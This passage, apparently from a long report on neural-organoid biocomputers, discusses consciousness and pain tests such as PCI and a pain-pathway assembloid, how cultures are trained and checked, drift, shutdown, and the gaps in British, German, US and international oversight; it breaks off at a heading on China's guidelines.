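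The perturbational complexity index (PCI) turns this difference into a number. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* sets out the calculation in three steps:

1. Record the response to the pulse, in this case with 62 electrodes for 300 thousandths of a second.
2. Work out where in the cortex the activity came from. Then fill in a grid of places and moments, with a 1 wherever the pulse had a statistically significant effect and a 0 everywhere else.
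3. Compress the grid with the Lempel–Ziv method, which is related to the one used for zip files, and see how many distinct patterns it takes to describe it.

The result still has to be scaled, because a larger grid needs more patterns. If *C* is the number of patterns, *L* the number of cells in the grid, and *H* the entropy that follows from the shares of ones and zeros, then

$$\mathrm{PCI} = \frac{C\,\log_2 L}{L\,H}$$

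In a grid with 6,000 cells, a tenth of them ones, *H* is about 0.47. If describing the grid takes 90 patterns, PCI is about 0.40, and if it takes only 30, PCI is about 0.13. A response that is the same everywhere scores low because it compresses well. Random noise compresses badly and would score high, but the second step removes most of it because noise doesn't recur after every pulse.

The index works well in people. *Neuromorphic Correlates of Artificial Consciousness* (2024) gives a range of 0.31 to 0.70 for awake volunteers and values below 0.31 for people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Patients in a vegetative state, who are awake but show no sign of awareness, scored between 0.19 and 0.31. Minimally conscious patients, who show some signs of awareness, scored between 0.32 and 0.49.

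Andrea Lavazza and the neuroscientist Marcello Massimini, one of the index's developers, have proposed using it on organoids. The index requires no senses, movement or cooperation, so it is well suited to testing a possible "island of awareness", a stream of experience that the outside world neither shapes nor can observe. A brain hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected to stop severe epilepsy is one candidate, since the patient can't report what happens in it. Wood and colleagues note that integrated information theory allows for such islands, and mention dreams and phantom limb pain as parallels. An isolated organoid would be an island if it were conscious at all. A biocomputer culture is less isolated, because its electrodes provide both input and output.

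#### The index in flat cultures

Colombi and colleagues, including Massimini, measured an adapted version of PCI in flat cultures of rat cortex. In nine experiments, they stimulated each culture with 120 pulses at each of two places and recorded the spikes that followed. They then added carbachol, a drug that acts like one of the chemicals that keep the brain awake, and repeated the stimulation an hour later.

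The drug made the cultures' spontaneous activity much more complex, but their response to a pulse kept roughly the same pattern, and PCI rose only moderately. Activating chemicals increase the complexity of the response more in whole brains and in slices of cortex. Colombi and colleagues suggest that cultures lack the wiring needed for a more complex response, such as feedback loops and strong sideways connections.

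This is the most relevant experiment for current biocomputers, since the cultures were flat and grew on arrays of about 60 electrodes. It gives some reason to think that a flat culture can't do what an awake cortex does, however active it appears. The cultures were untrained and came from rats, though, so someone should repeat the test on a human culture before and after months in a closed loop.

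#### Why the human threshold may not transfer

A score above 0.31 would not show that a culture is conscious, because the score depends on how researchers build the grid. In the rat experiment, the grid contained spikes from about two square millimetres of tissue, in steps of five milliseconds. The human grid contains activity from across the cortex, which researchers estimate from outside the skull. Changing the step size or the significance test could move a score above or below 0.31 with no change in the tissue.

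A deeper problem is that researchers can't calibrate a threshold for cultures the way they do for humans. They trust the human threshold because it separates conditions in which people usually report experiences from conditions in which they usually don't, and no culture can report an experience.

Slices of cortex respond in more complex ways when researchers add an activating drug, but few people think the drug makes the slices conscious. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) may therefore measure something that a whole brain needs to be conscious, but that a piece of cortex can have without being conscious.

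A high PCI score also would not favour one theory over the others. Owen and colleagues call PCI a simplified stand-in for Φ, and the 2026 review treats PCI's success as support for integrated information theory. But global workspace theory also predicts that activity spreads more widely in conscious people, so the same results fit it.

### What anaesthetics could add

Anaesthetics reliably make people unconscious, so researchers could give them to a culture and see what changes. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* reports that the perturbational complexity index (PCI) drops sharply in rats under general anaesthesia. The study suggests that this happens because neurons briefly fall silent after the electrical pulse, which cuts the response short.

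Anaesthetics are hard to use as a test for consciousness in a culture because they affect far more than consciousness. They alter the firing of neurons almost anywhere, including in a spinal cord, and ether can stop a mimosa plant from folding its leaves. If a culture became less active under an anaesthetic, that would show only that the drug works on its cells.

A more informative experiment would compare an anaesthetic, at the dose that makes people unconscious, with a drug that reduces firing by the same amount but leaves people awake at a comparable dose. If only the anaesthetic made the culture's responses simpler, the culture would share a specific feature with brains that lose consciousness. This would not prove that the culture had been conscious, but it would be stronger evidence than a general drop in activity.

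### Behaviour that suggests feeling in animals

A review of sentience in crabs and octopuses for the British government used eight criteria. Some concern anatomy, such as whether the animal has nociceptors and whether these connect to brain regions that combine different senses. Others concern behaviour, such as whether it learns new ways to avoid harm, tends a wound, or seeks out a painkiller when injured.

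One of the most persuasive criteria is a motivational trade-off. A hermit crab that receives a small electric shock is less likely to leave its shell if the shell is good. A simple reflex would make it leave regardless of the shell's quality, so the crab seems to weigh the shock against the value of the shell.

A trained culture could probably produce behaviour that looks like a trade-off. Suppose engineers changed the smell-tracking task so that some food lay behind squares that triggered random pulses. After enough training, the culture might cross those squares only when the smell of food was strong. But a small conventional program could learn the same behaviour by adding two numbers.

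The crab's behaviour is better evidence of feeling than the culture's because nobody trained crabs to pass a test for feeling, and their nervous systems evolved to protect a body from damage. In the culture, experimenters choose what counts as food, what counts as harm and which response they follow with a regular burst of stimulation.

Experimenters also choose what counts as an action. If someone swapped "left" and "right" in the decoder, the same spikes would steer the animal away from the food instead of towards it. A crab's withdrawal from a shock doesn't depend on anyone's labels.

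Matthew Owen says in the Undark interview that the DishBrain cultures learned in the way an algorithm learns that someone likes ski videos, or a grapevine learns to climb a trellis. The vine comparison probably understates what the cultures did, because their improvement depended on feedback. But short-lived changes in connections could explain this improvement, as they could in the cart-pole experiment.

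Behavioural tests would be more useful if they looked for abilities that nobody had trained. Participants at Asilomar suggested watching for signs that an organoid represents its own internal state. For instance, a culture low on glucose might begin to respond differently to a signal that had previously come before fresh nutrients. Experimenters would have to rule out that low glucose had simply weakened the culture's firing. The test would also need a signal linked to the cells' condition, which current games don't provide.

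### Why pain is a separate question

We would learn little about whether a culture feels pain from a positive result on most of these tests. Milford and colleagues distinguish creature consciousness, which means being awake and able to have experiences, from state consciousness, which concerns what a particular experience is like. PCI is evidence about creature consciousness, so two awake people could both score 0.5 even if one was relaxing in a bath and the other had a broken leg.

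Integrated information theory also separates the two questions. According to Owen and colleagues, it implies that an organoid, even one with a high Φ, feels pain only if the causal structure of its activity resembles the structure that corresponds to pain in a human brain.

A nervous system can also process damage without feeling pain. Nociception is the detection and transmission of damage signals. It continues to some extent under general anaesthesia, when a patient's spinal cord still responds to the surgeon's cuts. Pain is the unpleasant experience that nociception usually causes in a conscious person.

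#### The pain-pathway assembloid

In 2025 a Stanford group led by Sergiu Pașca built much of the human nociceptive pathway in a dish. The paper, *Human assembloid model of the ascending neural sensory pathway*, describes a row of four organoids that model the sensory neurons that carry signals from the skin, the part of the spinal cord that receives those signals, the thalamus, and the area of cortex that processes touch and pain.

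Goldman (2025) reports in *By re-creating neural pathway in dish, Stanford Medicine research may speed pain treatment* that each of the four organoids was about 2.5 millimetres wide and had close to a million cells. The researchers placed them side by side, and after about 100 days the organoids had fused into a chain almost a centimetre long, with nearly 4 million cells.

The group checked the connections with a modified rabies virus, which travels from neuron to neuron, and found that the sensory neurons connected to the spinal neurons, and the spinal neurons to the thalamic ones. They also recorded activity with electrodes and with calcium imaging, in which active cells light up under a microscope. They saw spontaneous waves of activity that began in the sensory organoid and passed through the spinal and thalamic organoids to the cortical one.

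They then tested whether the chain responded as a pain pathway should. Capsaicin, the substance that makes chili peppers burn, immediately triggered waves of activity. They also altered Nav1.7, a sodium channel that helps sensory neurons fire. People with one rare variant of its gene suffer extreme pain, and people without a working channel feel no pain.

| Version of Nav1.7 | Effect in people | Effect in the assembloid |
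|---|---|---|
| Overactive | Extreme pain | More frequent waves and excessive synchrony |
| Not working | No pain | Sensory neurons still fired, but the four parts no longer acted together |

The second result surprised the researchers. The sensory neurons still fired in response to a pain-inducing chemical, but the missing channel disrupted coordination across the whole chain.

#### Why its makers deny that it feels pain

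Pașca says that the assembloids "don't 'feel' any pain" because they lack the other brain regions that would have to process their signals before anyone felt something unpleasant. The tissue also resembles a very early stage of fetal development. Bannister, an outside expert quoted by The Scientist, agrees that the assembloid can't model the experience of pain, because it lacks the descending pathway through which the brain changes how strongly the spinal cord passes signals on.

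This argument is good but limited. It rests on a distinction that doctors know from patients on morphine, some of whom say that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. The brain regions that register a stimulus's location and strength may not be the ones that make it unpleasant.

Researchers can use such tissue to look for painkillers even if it lacks the parts of the brain that make a signal hurt. Pașca's group hopes to find drugs that stop sensory neurons from setting off too many waves, and a drug of that kind would work before the signal reached those parts.

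But the denial is an inference from anatomy that the group didn't test. It also relies on the absence of structures that researchers could add. It would need a new argument if an assembloid had a descending pathway, or tissue resembling the insula or the anterior cingulate cortex, two regions that contribute to the unpleasantness of pain. The assembloid has already weakened the earlier argument that organoids lack nociceptors, because its sensory neurons respond to capsaicin and connect to cortical tissue through two relays.

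The flat cultures in current biocomputers are much further from pain. They contain cortical or hippocampal neurons and no sensory neurons of this type. The random pulses that follow a missed ball may disrupt their activity, but the pulses don't travel along anything like a pain pathway.

### Results that should change an estimate

A test result should change someone's estimate only to the extent that it is more likely if the tissue is conscious than if it isn't. If *C* stands for "the tissue is conscious" and *E* for the result, the rule is

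$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(\text{not }C\mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)} \times \frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \text{not }C)}$$

Higher scores at *Doom* or another million neurons should barely raise anyone's estimate that a culture is conscious. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone gives a culture a 1 in 1,000 chance of being conscious, and thinks a conscious culture would have a 90 per cent chance of improving at a game and an unconscious one an 80 per cent chance. Seeing the culture improve should raise their estimate only to about 1.1 in 1,000. To reach 1 in 10, they would need a result that is 111 times as likely in conscious tissue as in unconscious tissue.

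The most worrying result would be an assembloid that met several criteria at once without training. For example, an assembloid with two-way connections between thalamus and cortex might begin to alternate between two states, like waking and sleep. Its responses to a pulse would be complex in one state and simple in the other. An anaesthetic would abolish the complex state, but a drug that reduced firing by the same amount would not. Under most of the theories in the table, at least part of this would be evidence for consciousness, and it would be difficult to explain as a side effect of task design.

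A possible sign of pain would be a response in tissue that models the brain regions involved in the unpleasantness of pain, if morphine reduced that response even while the signal from the sensory neurons still arrived at full strength. If the tissue also changed its own incoming signals through a descending pathway, its immaturity would be the only one of Pașca's reasons for denying pain that still applied.

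Other results should make people less worried. Researchers could measure PCI with the same kind of electrodes in awake bees, anaesthetised bees and cultures, which would follow the Asilomar proposal to compare organoids with simple animals. If cultures consistently responded more simply than an anaesthetised bee, their similar neuron counts would give much less reason for concern. If isolated spinal cord scored high, the index would be in doubt, and a high score in an organoid would no longer be a reason for alarm.

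The best evidence against consciousness would come from testing the tissue most likely to have it. Researchers could give an assembloid a blood supply, mature cortical layers, activating chemicals and months of practice in a closed loop. If its responses still looked like those of a brain in deep sleep, there would be little reason to suspect experience in a flat culture that had only the practice.

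## Whether their goals can be set, checked and stopped

People who run a biocomputer need to know whether it will do what they want, whatever they believe about its feelings. The answer depends partly on whether "goal" means the experimenter's target, the rule that triggers a training signal, or something the tissue tends to do by itself.

In the smell-tracking task described earlier, the target was for a simulated animal to reach food, but the feedback rule matched this target only roughly. Zhou and colleagues scored each move: 2 points for reaching food, minus 0.2 for hitting a wall, and otherwise the change in the strength of the smell. A score above zero triggered regular bursts of stimulation, and any other score triggered random pulses. The smell depended only on the distance to the food, so it didn't change when the animal turned on the spot. If the food was on the left and the animal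 correctly turned left, the score was zero, and the culture received the same random pulses as after a mistake.

The rule therefore directly reinforced only well-timed moves forward, and the cultures mainly learned when to go straight ahead. A correct turn could be reinforced only indirectly, by the burst that might follow the next move. Someone who watched the animal find more food might wrongly conclude that the culture had mainly learned to follow a smell.

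The tissue also changes in ways no experimenter chose. Under the worst 1 per cent of the settings that Zhou and colleagues tried, the cultures picked the right action 21 per cent of the time in the first episode and 16 per cent in the fifth. Guessing would give 33 per cent. Those cultures may well have adapted to the stimulation, but not towards the target. Engineers can define a target and program a feedback rule, but they can only influence how the tissue responds.

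### Four ways to shape what the cells do

The best-known method, used in DishBrain, stimulates the neurons unpredictably after errors. Laboratories that cite the same theory for this method can mean different things by "unpredictable". In their digit experiment, Schottlender and colleagues used a train of 5 pulses a second, which they considered unpredictable because it was much slower than the neurons' typical rhythm. The choice of electrodes also affected accuracy. In the best session with four electrodes for each training signal, accuracy rose by almost four percentage points once feedback began. With 16 electrodes for each signal it barely rose, and when some of the electrodes were drifting it fell.

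Zhou and colleagues call the random pulses "plasticity inducing" because the pulses are meant to encourage new patterns of response. They avoid the word "punishment", and they describe outcomes as favourable only from the designer's point of view.

A second method, which Shahaf and Marom used in 2001, stops the stimulation when the culture succeeds. The end of the pulses is the only training signal. One explanation is that the pulses keep disturbing the network's connections until some pattern makes the pulses stop, which leaves that pattern undisturbed. The method can only strengthen a response that the culture already sometimes produces by chance.

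In the pole-balancing experiment, an algorithm chose which pairs of neurons to stimulate based on how much each pair had helped so far. Engineers can use this method without a theory of what neurons avoid or prefer, but they may never learn why stimulating a particular pair helps. They also can't reuse the results in another organoid, because its neurons connect differently.

FinalSpark's platform adds a chemical method. The organoid sits in liquid containing dopamine locked inside a light-sensitive molecule, and a flash of ultraviolet light releases the dopamine when the software detects the desired activity. In animals, dopamine helps strengthen recently active connections, but dedicated neurons deliver it to particular places in the brain, whereas the flash releases it all around the tissue. Delivering dopamine at the right moment doesn't show that an organoid will learn a task from it.

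The electrical methods work only if a pulse has a fairly predictable effect. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* (Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier, 2026) measured these effects on FinalSpark's organoids. The number of spikes rose almost in proportion to the number of pulses, while currents below 4 microamperes rarely had any effect. After a single pulse, activity usually returned to its earlier level within 60 milliseconds. Stimulating a different electrode moved the centre of activity by about 0.02 millimetres, but the direction of the shift didn't simply follow the electrode's position. An operator could therefore predict the amount of activity better than its location.

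The encoder also has to present inputs in a form that the tissue can distinguish. Schottlender and colleagues compared four ways of turning a pixel's brightness into pulses: the pulse rate, the spacing of pulses within a short burst, the delay before the first pulse, and the timing relative to a regular rhythm. Bursts worked best, though the researchers also ran by far the most sessions with them. With four symbols instead of two, the best accuracy fell from 95.6 to 50.6 per cent; guessing among four would give 25 per cent.

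### Where the learning happens

In 2023, Cai and colleagues used an organoid reservoir called Brainoware for speech recognition. *Brain Organoids Power New Wave of Computer Science Innovation* (Cincinnati Children's, 2023) describes researchers training this "tiny biocomputer" to recognise different speakers. The researchers directly trained only the software that read the organoid's activity. The organoid may also have changed, since Cai and colleagues found that a drug that blocks plasticity removed the improvement in performance. But the tissue received no feedback on which answers were right, so any such change came from exposure to the sounds, not from pursuit of a target.

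The Braille experiment shows that high accuracy can reveal little about the tissue. A robot arm slid a touch sensor over each of the 26 letters, ten times at each of five depths. Software divided each recording into eight regions, one for each electrode under the organoid, and turned four features of the touch into four settings of the electrodes' pulses. Stronger contact meant more pulses, for example. A conventional classifier then predicted the letter from the number of spikes at each electrode. The organoids received no feedback.

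The classifier was right 61 per cent of the time on average with one organoid, and 83 per cent with three. Guessing would give about 4 per cent. When Liu and colleagues gave the same classifier the pulse settings directly, without any organoid, it reached 82 per cent. The pulses already contained the information about the letter, and three organoids together preserved nearly all of it, whereas a single organoid lost some.

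The publisher's announcement, *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* (2026), says that scientists aren't sure why three organoids did so much better than one. A likely reason is that the classifier received 24 spike counts instead of eight, so information that one organoid lost could still be present in another.

Liu and colleagues argue that the organoids still contribute something, because the combined system performed better with noise. With artificial errors in half the channels, the three-organoid system scored between 68 and 83 per cent, and the system without organoids between 55 and 67 per cent. However, the researchers added the errors to the spike counts, after the tissue had responded. The organoid system also had three readings for every region of the sensor, while the other system had one. A fairer test would give the system without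 organoids three separately corrupted copies of the pulse settings.

This year's *Doom* demonstration is harder to interpret, because its programmer trained the software around the cells as well. The encoder might learn that one pattern of pulses reliably causes a spike at one electrode, while the decoder learns to treat that spike as "shoot". The software would then have learned the game, and the cells would only be relaying its signals. Or the decoder might learn a habit that suits the game, such as constantly turning and firing, regardless of what the cells do. The cells might also have learned something themselves, but a video of the game would look much the same in all three cases.

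*Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) reports on a robot that Cortical Labs connected to cultured neurons. A walking robot needs to balance, place its feet and choose a direction, and footage of it walking doesn't show which of these tasks depend on the cells.

Some researchers want both the neurons and the software to learn. Barros, López Bernal and Scherer (2026), in *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence*, propose a category for systems in which neurons and an AI model influence each other and both measurably adapt as a result. They warn that when several parts adapt at once, it becomes hard to explain an improvement or assign responsibility for what the system does. Faults would also be hard to correct. Retraining the software might remove the unwanted behaviour, or it might only compensate for a change in the tissue that is still going on.

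### Checking one system

An experimenter can check what the cells contribute by replacing them with noise or a recording, freezing the software, reversing the target, and retesting after a rest. Zhou and colleagues went further with these checks than most, although they ran some only in part.

| Check | What it could reveal | What Zhou and colleagues did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the cells | The task is easy, or the electronics solve it | Used random spikes, replayed spontaneous activity, and chips without cells | The best cultures scored 3.6 to 5.6 times as high as the replayed activity |
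| Freeze the software | The encoder or decoder is learning | Fixed both during each trial | The cultures still improved |
| Reverse the target | The culture drifted in a direction that happened to suit the task | Relabelled the actions in existing recordings | Most of the improvement disappeared, except when only left and right were swapped |
| Retest after a rest | The improvement is a brief change of state | Put two-minute rests between five short episodes | The best result came in the fifth episode |

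The cell-free chips chose the right action only about 10 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The decoder may have had almost no spikes to count and kept choosing the same action. An animal that always went forward would soon be stuck against a wall, with the food rarely straight ahead. If that is what happened, the control shows that the electronics can't solve the task alone, but it is little evidence of how a network that passes signals on without learning would perform.

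The replayed recording has a similar limit, because spontaneous activity doesn't respond to the smell. A harder test would use responses that a culture gave to the same pulses before training. Barros and colleagues suggest a version of this for systems in which each step depends on the last. If stored or shuffled responses work as well as live ones, the system doesn't depend on the living tissue's reaction to what has just happened.

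The improvement came late. In the best 1 per cent of settings, the cultures chose the right action 39 per cent of the time in both the first and fourth episodes, then 53 per cent in the fifth. In the best 10 per cent of settings, the figure rose from 35 to 42 per cent over the five episodes.

When Zhou and colleagues swapped "left" and "right" in the recordings, about two-thirds of the upward trend remained. This fits a culture that had learned when to go forward but little about which way to turn. Relabelling old recordings can't show how a culture would respond to new feedback, but a live reversal could test this. Researchers would wait until a culture had improved, then give it regular bursts for moving away from food. If the feedback controls the behaviour, the animal should gradually start to avoid food. If it doesn't, the operators may have no reliable way to correct a culture that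 has learned the wrong thing.

The researchers restarted every episode from the same random seed, so the food appeared in the same sequence of places. A culture could have improved by developing a bias that suited this sequence, such as going forward more often. Moving the food would be another useful check, because it would show whether the improvement carried over to a different layout.

### How the researchers confirmed the 12 settings

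Zhou and colleagues began with 1,296 combinations of six settings, including the strength of the pulses and the fastest pulse rate. In the first round, 16 cultures played for 30 moves at a time. A trial counted as a top performer if it beat 99 per cent of the trials with random spikes. About 13 of the 1,296 combinations would pass such a threshold by chance, so the first round couldn't show on its own that any combination worked.

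The researchers then tested 64 combinations four times each, on longer tasks and with ten other cultures. Twelve consistently did better than the controls. These were all the combinations of three maximum pulse rates, two pulse widths and two clock speeds, with the other three settings unchanged. If each passed separately, this pattern is reassuring, because combinations that passed by luck would probably be scattered among the 64.

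The second round was used both to select the 12 and to measure how well they worked, which tends to make them look better than they are. The comparison between the best and worst 1 per cent of settings has a similar weakness, because sorting pure noise by score would also produce a high-scoring group and a low-scoring one. The comparison with cell-free chips and relabelled actions is stronger evidence, but the best group still benefited from being selected.

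Zhou and colleagues also report learning when they applied the same settings to different cultures in other sessions. This is the right kind of confirmation, but it would be more convincing if another laboratory repeated it with the 12 settings fixed in advance. The original experiment also left only two minutes between trials, the same as between episodes, so the effects of one setting could have carried over into the test of the next.

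The search took more than 4,000 hours of interaction across 26 cultures, or about 150 hours each. A customer who reuses the settings doesn't have to repeat that work. But if each new task needs its own search, most of the effort of "teaching" a culture will go into finding pulses it can learn from.

### How fair the comparison with software was

At the best settings, the cultures scored 18 per cent higher than a deep Q-network in one long episode and 25 per cent higher over five short ones. A deep Q-network is a program that learns by trial and error to estimate how much reward each move will bring. The cultures and the network each had 150 moves in which to learn.

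The comparison favored the software in some respects. The researchers tried about 9,500 versions of the program, compared with 1,296 settings for the cultures, and chose the versions that did best with so little practice. They also compared the same top percentage of both. Even so, every version they tested needed at least four times as many episodes to match the cultures' final score.

But a deep Q-network is a poor test of whether neurons beat software on this task. It normally stores its experiences and learns from them many times, but here it could use each one only once. The task has three smell readings and three moves, so a much simpler program could keep a table of nine numbers and update one after each move. Zhou and colleagues left out such methods because these methods don't capture the complex learning dynamics of neural networks. That is reasonable for comparing two kinds of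 network, but an engineer who wanted the task done would use the table.

The limit of 150 moves also favours the cultures, because a program can make extra moves in a simulation in almost no time. The researchers let the program continue for up to 1,000 episodes, and its performance levelled off at about 75 per cent of the maximum reward. At 30 moves an episode and six seconds a move, 1,000 episodes would take a culture 50 hours. The result does support the claim that cultures can improve after very little experience. This would matter most in tasks where each attempt takes a lot of time or money, which is not the case in a simulated grid.

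### Copying, rollback and drift

Engineers often don't understand why a software network behaves as it does, but they can save it, copy it and test it repeatedly from the same starting point. They can't do most of this with a neural culture.

| | Software network | Neural culture |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Engineers can read every weight, though they may not know what it does | Electrodes pick up some of the spikes, but not the strength of the connections |
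| Copying | Exact and cheap | Possible only for the surrounding software |
| Rollback | Reload a saved version | No saved state to return to |
| Repeat testing | Starts from the same state every time | Each test may change the culture |
| Drift | None unless someone changes the weights | Accuracy can fall within hours |
| Lifespan | As long as someone keeps the file | Weeks to months |

Freezing the cells doesn't make it possible to return a trained culture to an earlier state. Zhou and colleagues freeze neurons as loose cells, before placing them on a chip. The network forms after thawing, so the frozen cells don't preserve anything a culture has learned.

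In *Computing with Living Neurons*, Kim, Dou and colleagues (2026) measured drift in cultures of mouse motor neurons. They engineered the cells to respond to blue light and trained a software readout to tell ten patterns of flashes apart. After an hour of training, they froze the readout and tested it for 12 hours. The most suitable type of culture started at about 80 per cent accuracy, but this declined after the first hour or two. By about four hours, the neural responses to different patterns had become too similar to separate reliably.

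A faint background light that pulsed once a second kept the neurons' bursts in step with the inputs. With the light, accuracy stayed above 60 per cent for about six hours, roughly three and a half times as long as before. After that, the cultures gradually stopped responding to rapid flashes, which Kim and colleagues think software can't fix.

They also transferred a trained function from one culture to another, a procedure they call Knowledge Transplant. They start with an "expert" culture that already has a trained readout, and pick a "student" with a similar pattern of spontaneous activity. They show the student a few of the inputs and work out a mathematical transformation, *T*, that converts its responses into the form the expert's would take. If *r* is the student's activity, the output is then

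$$y = W_{\text{expert}}\,T\,r$$

The student can use the expert's readout almost immediately. Within about 10 minutes of further adjustment, the adjusted readout beat the best performance of one trained from scratch, and after an hour it was about 20 per cent ahead.

This method is useful for replacing a dying culture, but its name is misleading. It copies the weights of the software readout and does not change the connections in the student culture. It works because the learned function was already in the software. In a closed-loop system with a fixed decoder, any learning is stored in the connections between cells, so this method cannot transfer it.

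Repeated testing can impair the tissue's performance. In *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*, Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues (2026) gave two organoids ten pulses a day on five days within a week, and stimulated a third organoid of the same age only on the last day. The third organoid responded across about 93 per cent of the array, compared with about 10 per cent for the other two. The repeatedly stimulated organoids still responded strongly to the first pulse of the day, but could no longer sustain that response over the session.

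This is an early result from only three organoids, and the pulses were about 40 times as strong as those in the best CL1 settings. But it matters for certifying biocomputers. A software company can run many safety tests on a model and then release the same version, but if testing changes a culture, the customer receives it in a different state from the one the inspector measured.

A longer lifespan wouldn't solve this by itself. Barros and colleagues note that organoids can stay active for more than 100 days, but demonstrations of adaptive tasks have used sessions as short as 20 minutes. They propose a near-term target of 24 hours of continuous closed-loop operation, with limits set in advance on how far performance may drift. They also want each type of culture to have a datasheet, like those for electronic components, listing its input and output limits and what it needs to stay alive.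 A datasheet could describe what most cultures of a type do, but operators would still have to test each culture and keep testing it during use.

### Switching a culture off

Stopping a biocomputer is easy, because its neurons die without life support. In some of the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a person changed the nutrient liquid by hand every day. The neurons have no control over this supply and receive no signal about it, so there is no reason to expect a culture to resist being switched off. Nobody can run a stolen copy elsewhere, either.

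Talavera and Ulmann list "mortal computing" among the potential benefits of organoids. In mortal computing, what a machine learns is inseparable from its hardware and is lost when the hardware dies. People usually defend it as a way to save energy, but it also helps with control, because cutting off life support ends the system permanently.

An operator rarely needs to kill the cells to stop the system. Disconnecting the decoder stops the culture from affecting anything outside the dish, and turning off the stimulation ends the training. Both steps take effect immediately and leave the cells alive. In a hybrid system, the operator also has to stop the software, because an AI model trained alongside the neurons could keep sending commands after they die.

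If the culture had moral status, cutting its life support would be closer to killing an animal than to closing a program. Nobody can restore a dead culture, whereas a paused program can resume from the same state. A sentient culture might have no right to be kept alive, but its owner would still have a duty not to make it suffer.

An operator who thinks a culture might feel something should give it an anaesthetic before turning off its oxygen supply. In a brain, neurons deprived of oxygen can discharge together in a large wave before they fall silent.

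Moral status would seldom make it harder to stop a dangerous system, because disconnecting the output removes the danger without harming the cells. The conflict would be over money, since someone would have to keep paying to feed a culture that no longer earned anything, though a CL1 culture would live a few months at most. It's also unclear whether surviving without any input would be good for the culture.

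### Training with signals that might hurt

If a culture could suffer, and if random pulses felt bad to it, training would be a worse problem than shutdown because it happens so often. In the smell-tracking task, training signals took up two-thirds of the running time. If the 4,000 hours include these signals and half the moves led to random pulses, the cultures received random pulses for about 1,300 hours. Some of these pulses followed correct turns. A feedback rule that matched the target better would have avoided those, and might also have taught the cultures more.

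Under the same assumption, the method that stops stimulation on success would be the hardest to defend. It would expose the culture to something unpleasant until the culture gave the desired response, with relief as the only reward. Choosing neurons by algorithm is difficult to judge, because the algorithm selects whatever improves performance and does not measure what the stimulation feels like. Using dopamine may not be kinder, since its link with reward in animals depends on circuits that an organoid may lack.

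It's unclear whether a culture would still learn if an operator left out the random pulses and kept only the regular bursts. DishBrain's silent condition didn't test this because it left out both. A laboratory could test it on the smell-tracking task with the equipment it already has.

Reservoir computing avoids the problem of "punishment" because the software does the learning and the tissue never receives a signal for being wrong. The tissue still receives a lot of stimulation. Kim and colleagues, for example, presented 3,600 patterns of light in an hour of training. But because the inputs do not have to push the cells towards a target, the operator can make them as weak and infrequent as the task allows.

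## The rules that now cover research on neural tissue

If a researcher at an American university turns a volunteer's blood cells into stem cells, grows neurons from them and trains the neurons to play a game, an institutional review board, which protects people who take part in research, checks how the researcher recruits the volunteer and obtains consent. An animal care and use committee has nothing to review because the work uses no live animals. Some universities also have a stem-cell research oversight committee, but the guidelines it follows require little when the tissue stays in a dish. After the blood is donated, quite possibly nobody outside the laboratory has to approve what happens to the neurons.

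In Prabhune (2025), *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics*, legal scholar Henry Greely says that one board oversees research on human subjects and another oversees research on animals, but "there's no regulatory setup that's looking at the organoids as organoids."

Animal committees review experiments that take neurons from mouse embryos or transplant human organoids into rats, but their role is to protect the pregnant mouse or the rat. According to the report of the 2025 Asilomar Conference, these committees also assume that a species has fixed capacities, although a graft of human brain tissue might change them. All of these boards judge one proposal at a time, so none of them would notice if the combined work of many laboratories was approaching a worrying threshold.

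### Where the law stops

In May 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British ethics body, published *Neural Organoids*, a report with the same main title as the journal article discussed earlier. The report sets out what British law covers at each stage. The table shows the law in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

| Stage | Cells from an adult's blood or skin | Cells from an embryo |
|---|---|---|
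| Donation | The Human Tissue Act 2004 requires consent | Embryo research needs a licence |
| Stem-cell line | Outside the Act, which excludes material created outside the body | The UK Stem Cell Bank's committee approves each project |
| Organoid | No law or regulator | No law or regulator beyond the bank's approval, which has no statutory force |

Two identical organoids can therefore receive different scrutiny depending on where their cells came from. The stem cells used for commercial biocomputers usually come from adults, the less supervised source. Parliament passed the Act in 2004 in response to scandals in which hospitals kept patients' organs without proper consent, and it had no reason then to consider brain tissue grown from a blood sample.

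The rules in Germany and the United States also focus on embryos. German researchers may use embryonic stem-cell lines only if the lines are imported and date from before May 2007, and a federal institute has to license each project. Neither restriction applies to stem cells made from adult tissue. In the US, the main federal guidelines cover the source of embryonic lines and apply to publicly funded work. Organoids made from adult cells are largely unregulated at the federal level, and privately funded laboratories have even more freedom.

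The Nuffield report points out that companies may have no ethics board, and that people who rent FinalSpark's organoids do not have to disclose what they will use them for.

### The international guidelines

University stem-cell committees rely on guidelines from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR). The society updated these in August 2025 but changed only the section on embryo models (ISSCR, 2025), so the position on neural organoids dates from 2021. The guidelines state that there is no evidence that organoids are conscious or feel pain, but that researchers should watch for ethical issues as they let the tissue mature for longer or join several organoids together.

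According to the Asilomar report, the guidelines require only reporting for organoids in a dish, however complex they are. Wood and colleagues describe organoids as exempt from some of the society's oversight. On either description, no committee has to approve the research.

The society is stricter about embryo models, clusters of stem cells that resemble an early embryo. The working group behind the 2025 update recommended that all research on three-dimensional embryo models "should undergo appropriate review", have a clear scientific rationale and keep to defined time limits. A four-part assembloid that responds to capsaicin needs less approval than an embryo model, although it is much closer to having a working nervous system. The difference in approval makes sense if the worry is creating something that could become a person, but not if the worry is creating something that could feel.

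The other standard reference is a 2021 report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. It concluded that neural organoids had no more moral standing than other human neural tissue in a dish, and that scientists should revisit the question as organoids became more complex. Nothing has replaced it. The academies write such reports only when someone pays for them, and participants at Asilomar thought the academies might never write another on organoids.

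Both documents appeared before the 2022 DishBrain paper, so they could not cover neurons that play games or a company that sells such neurons.

### China's guidelines

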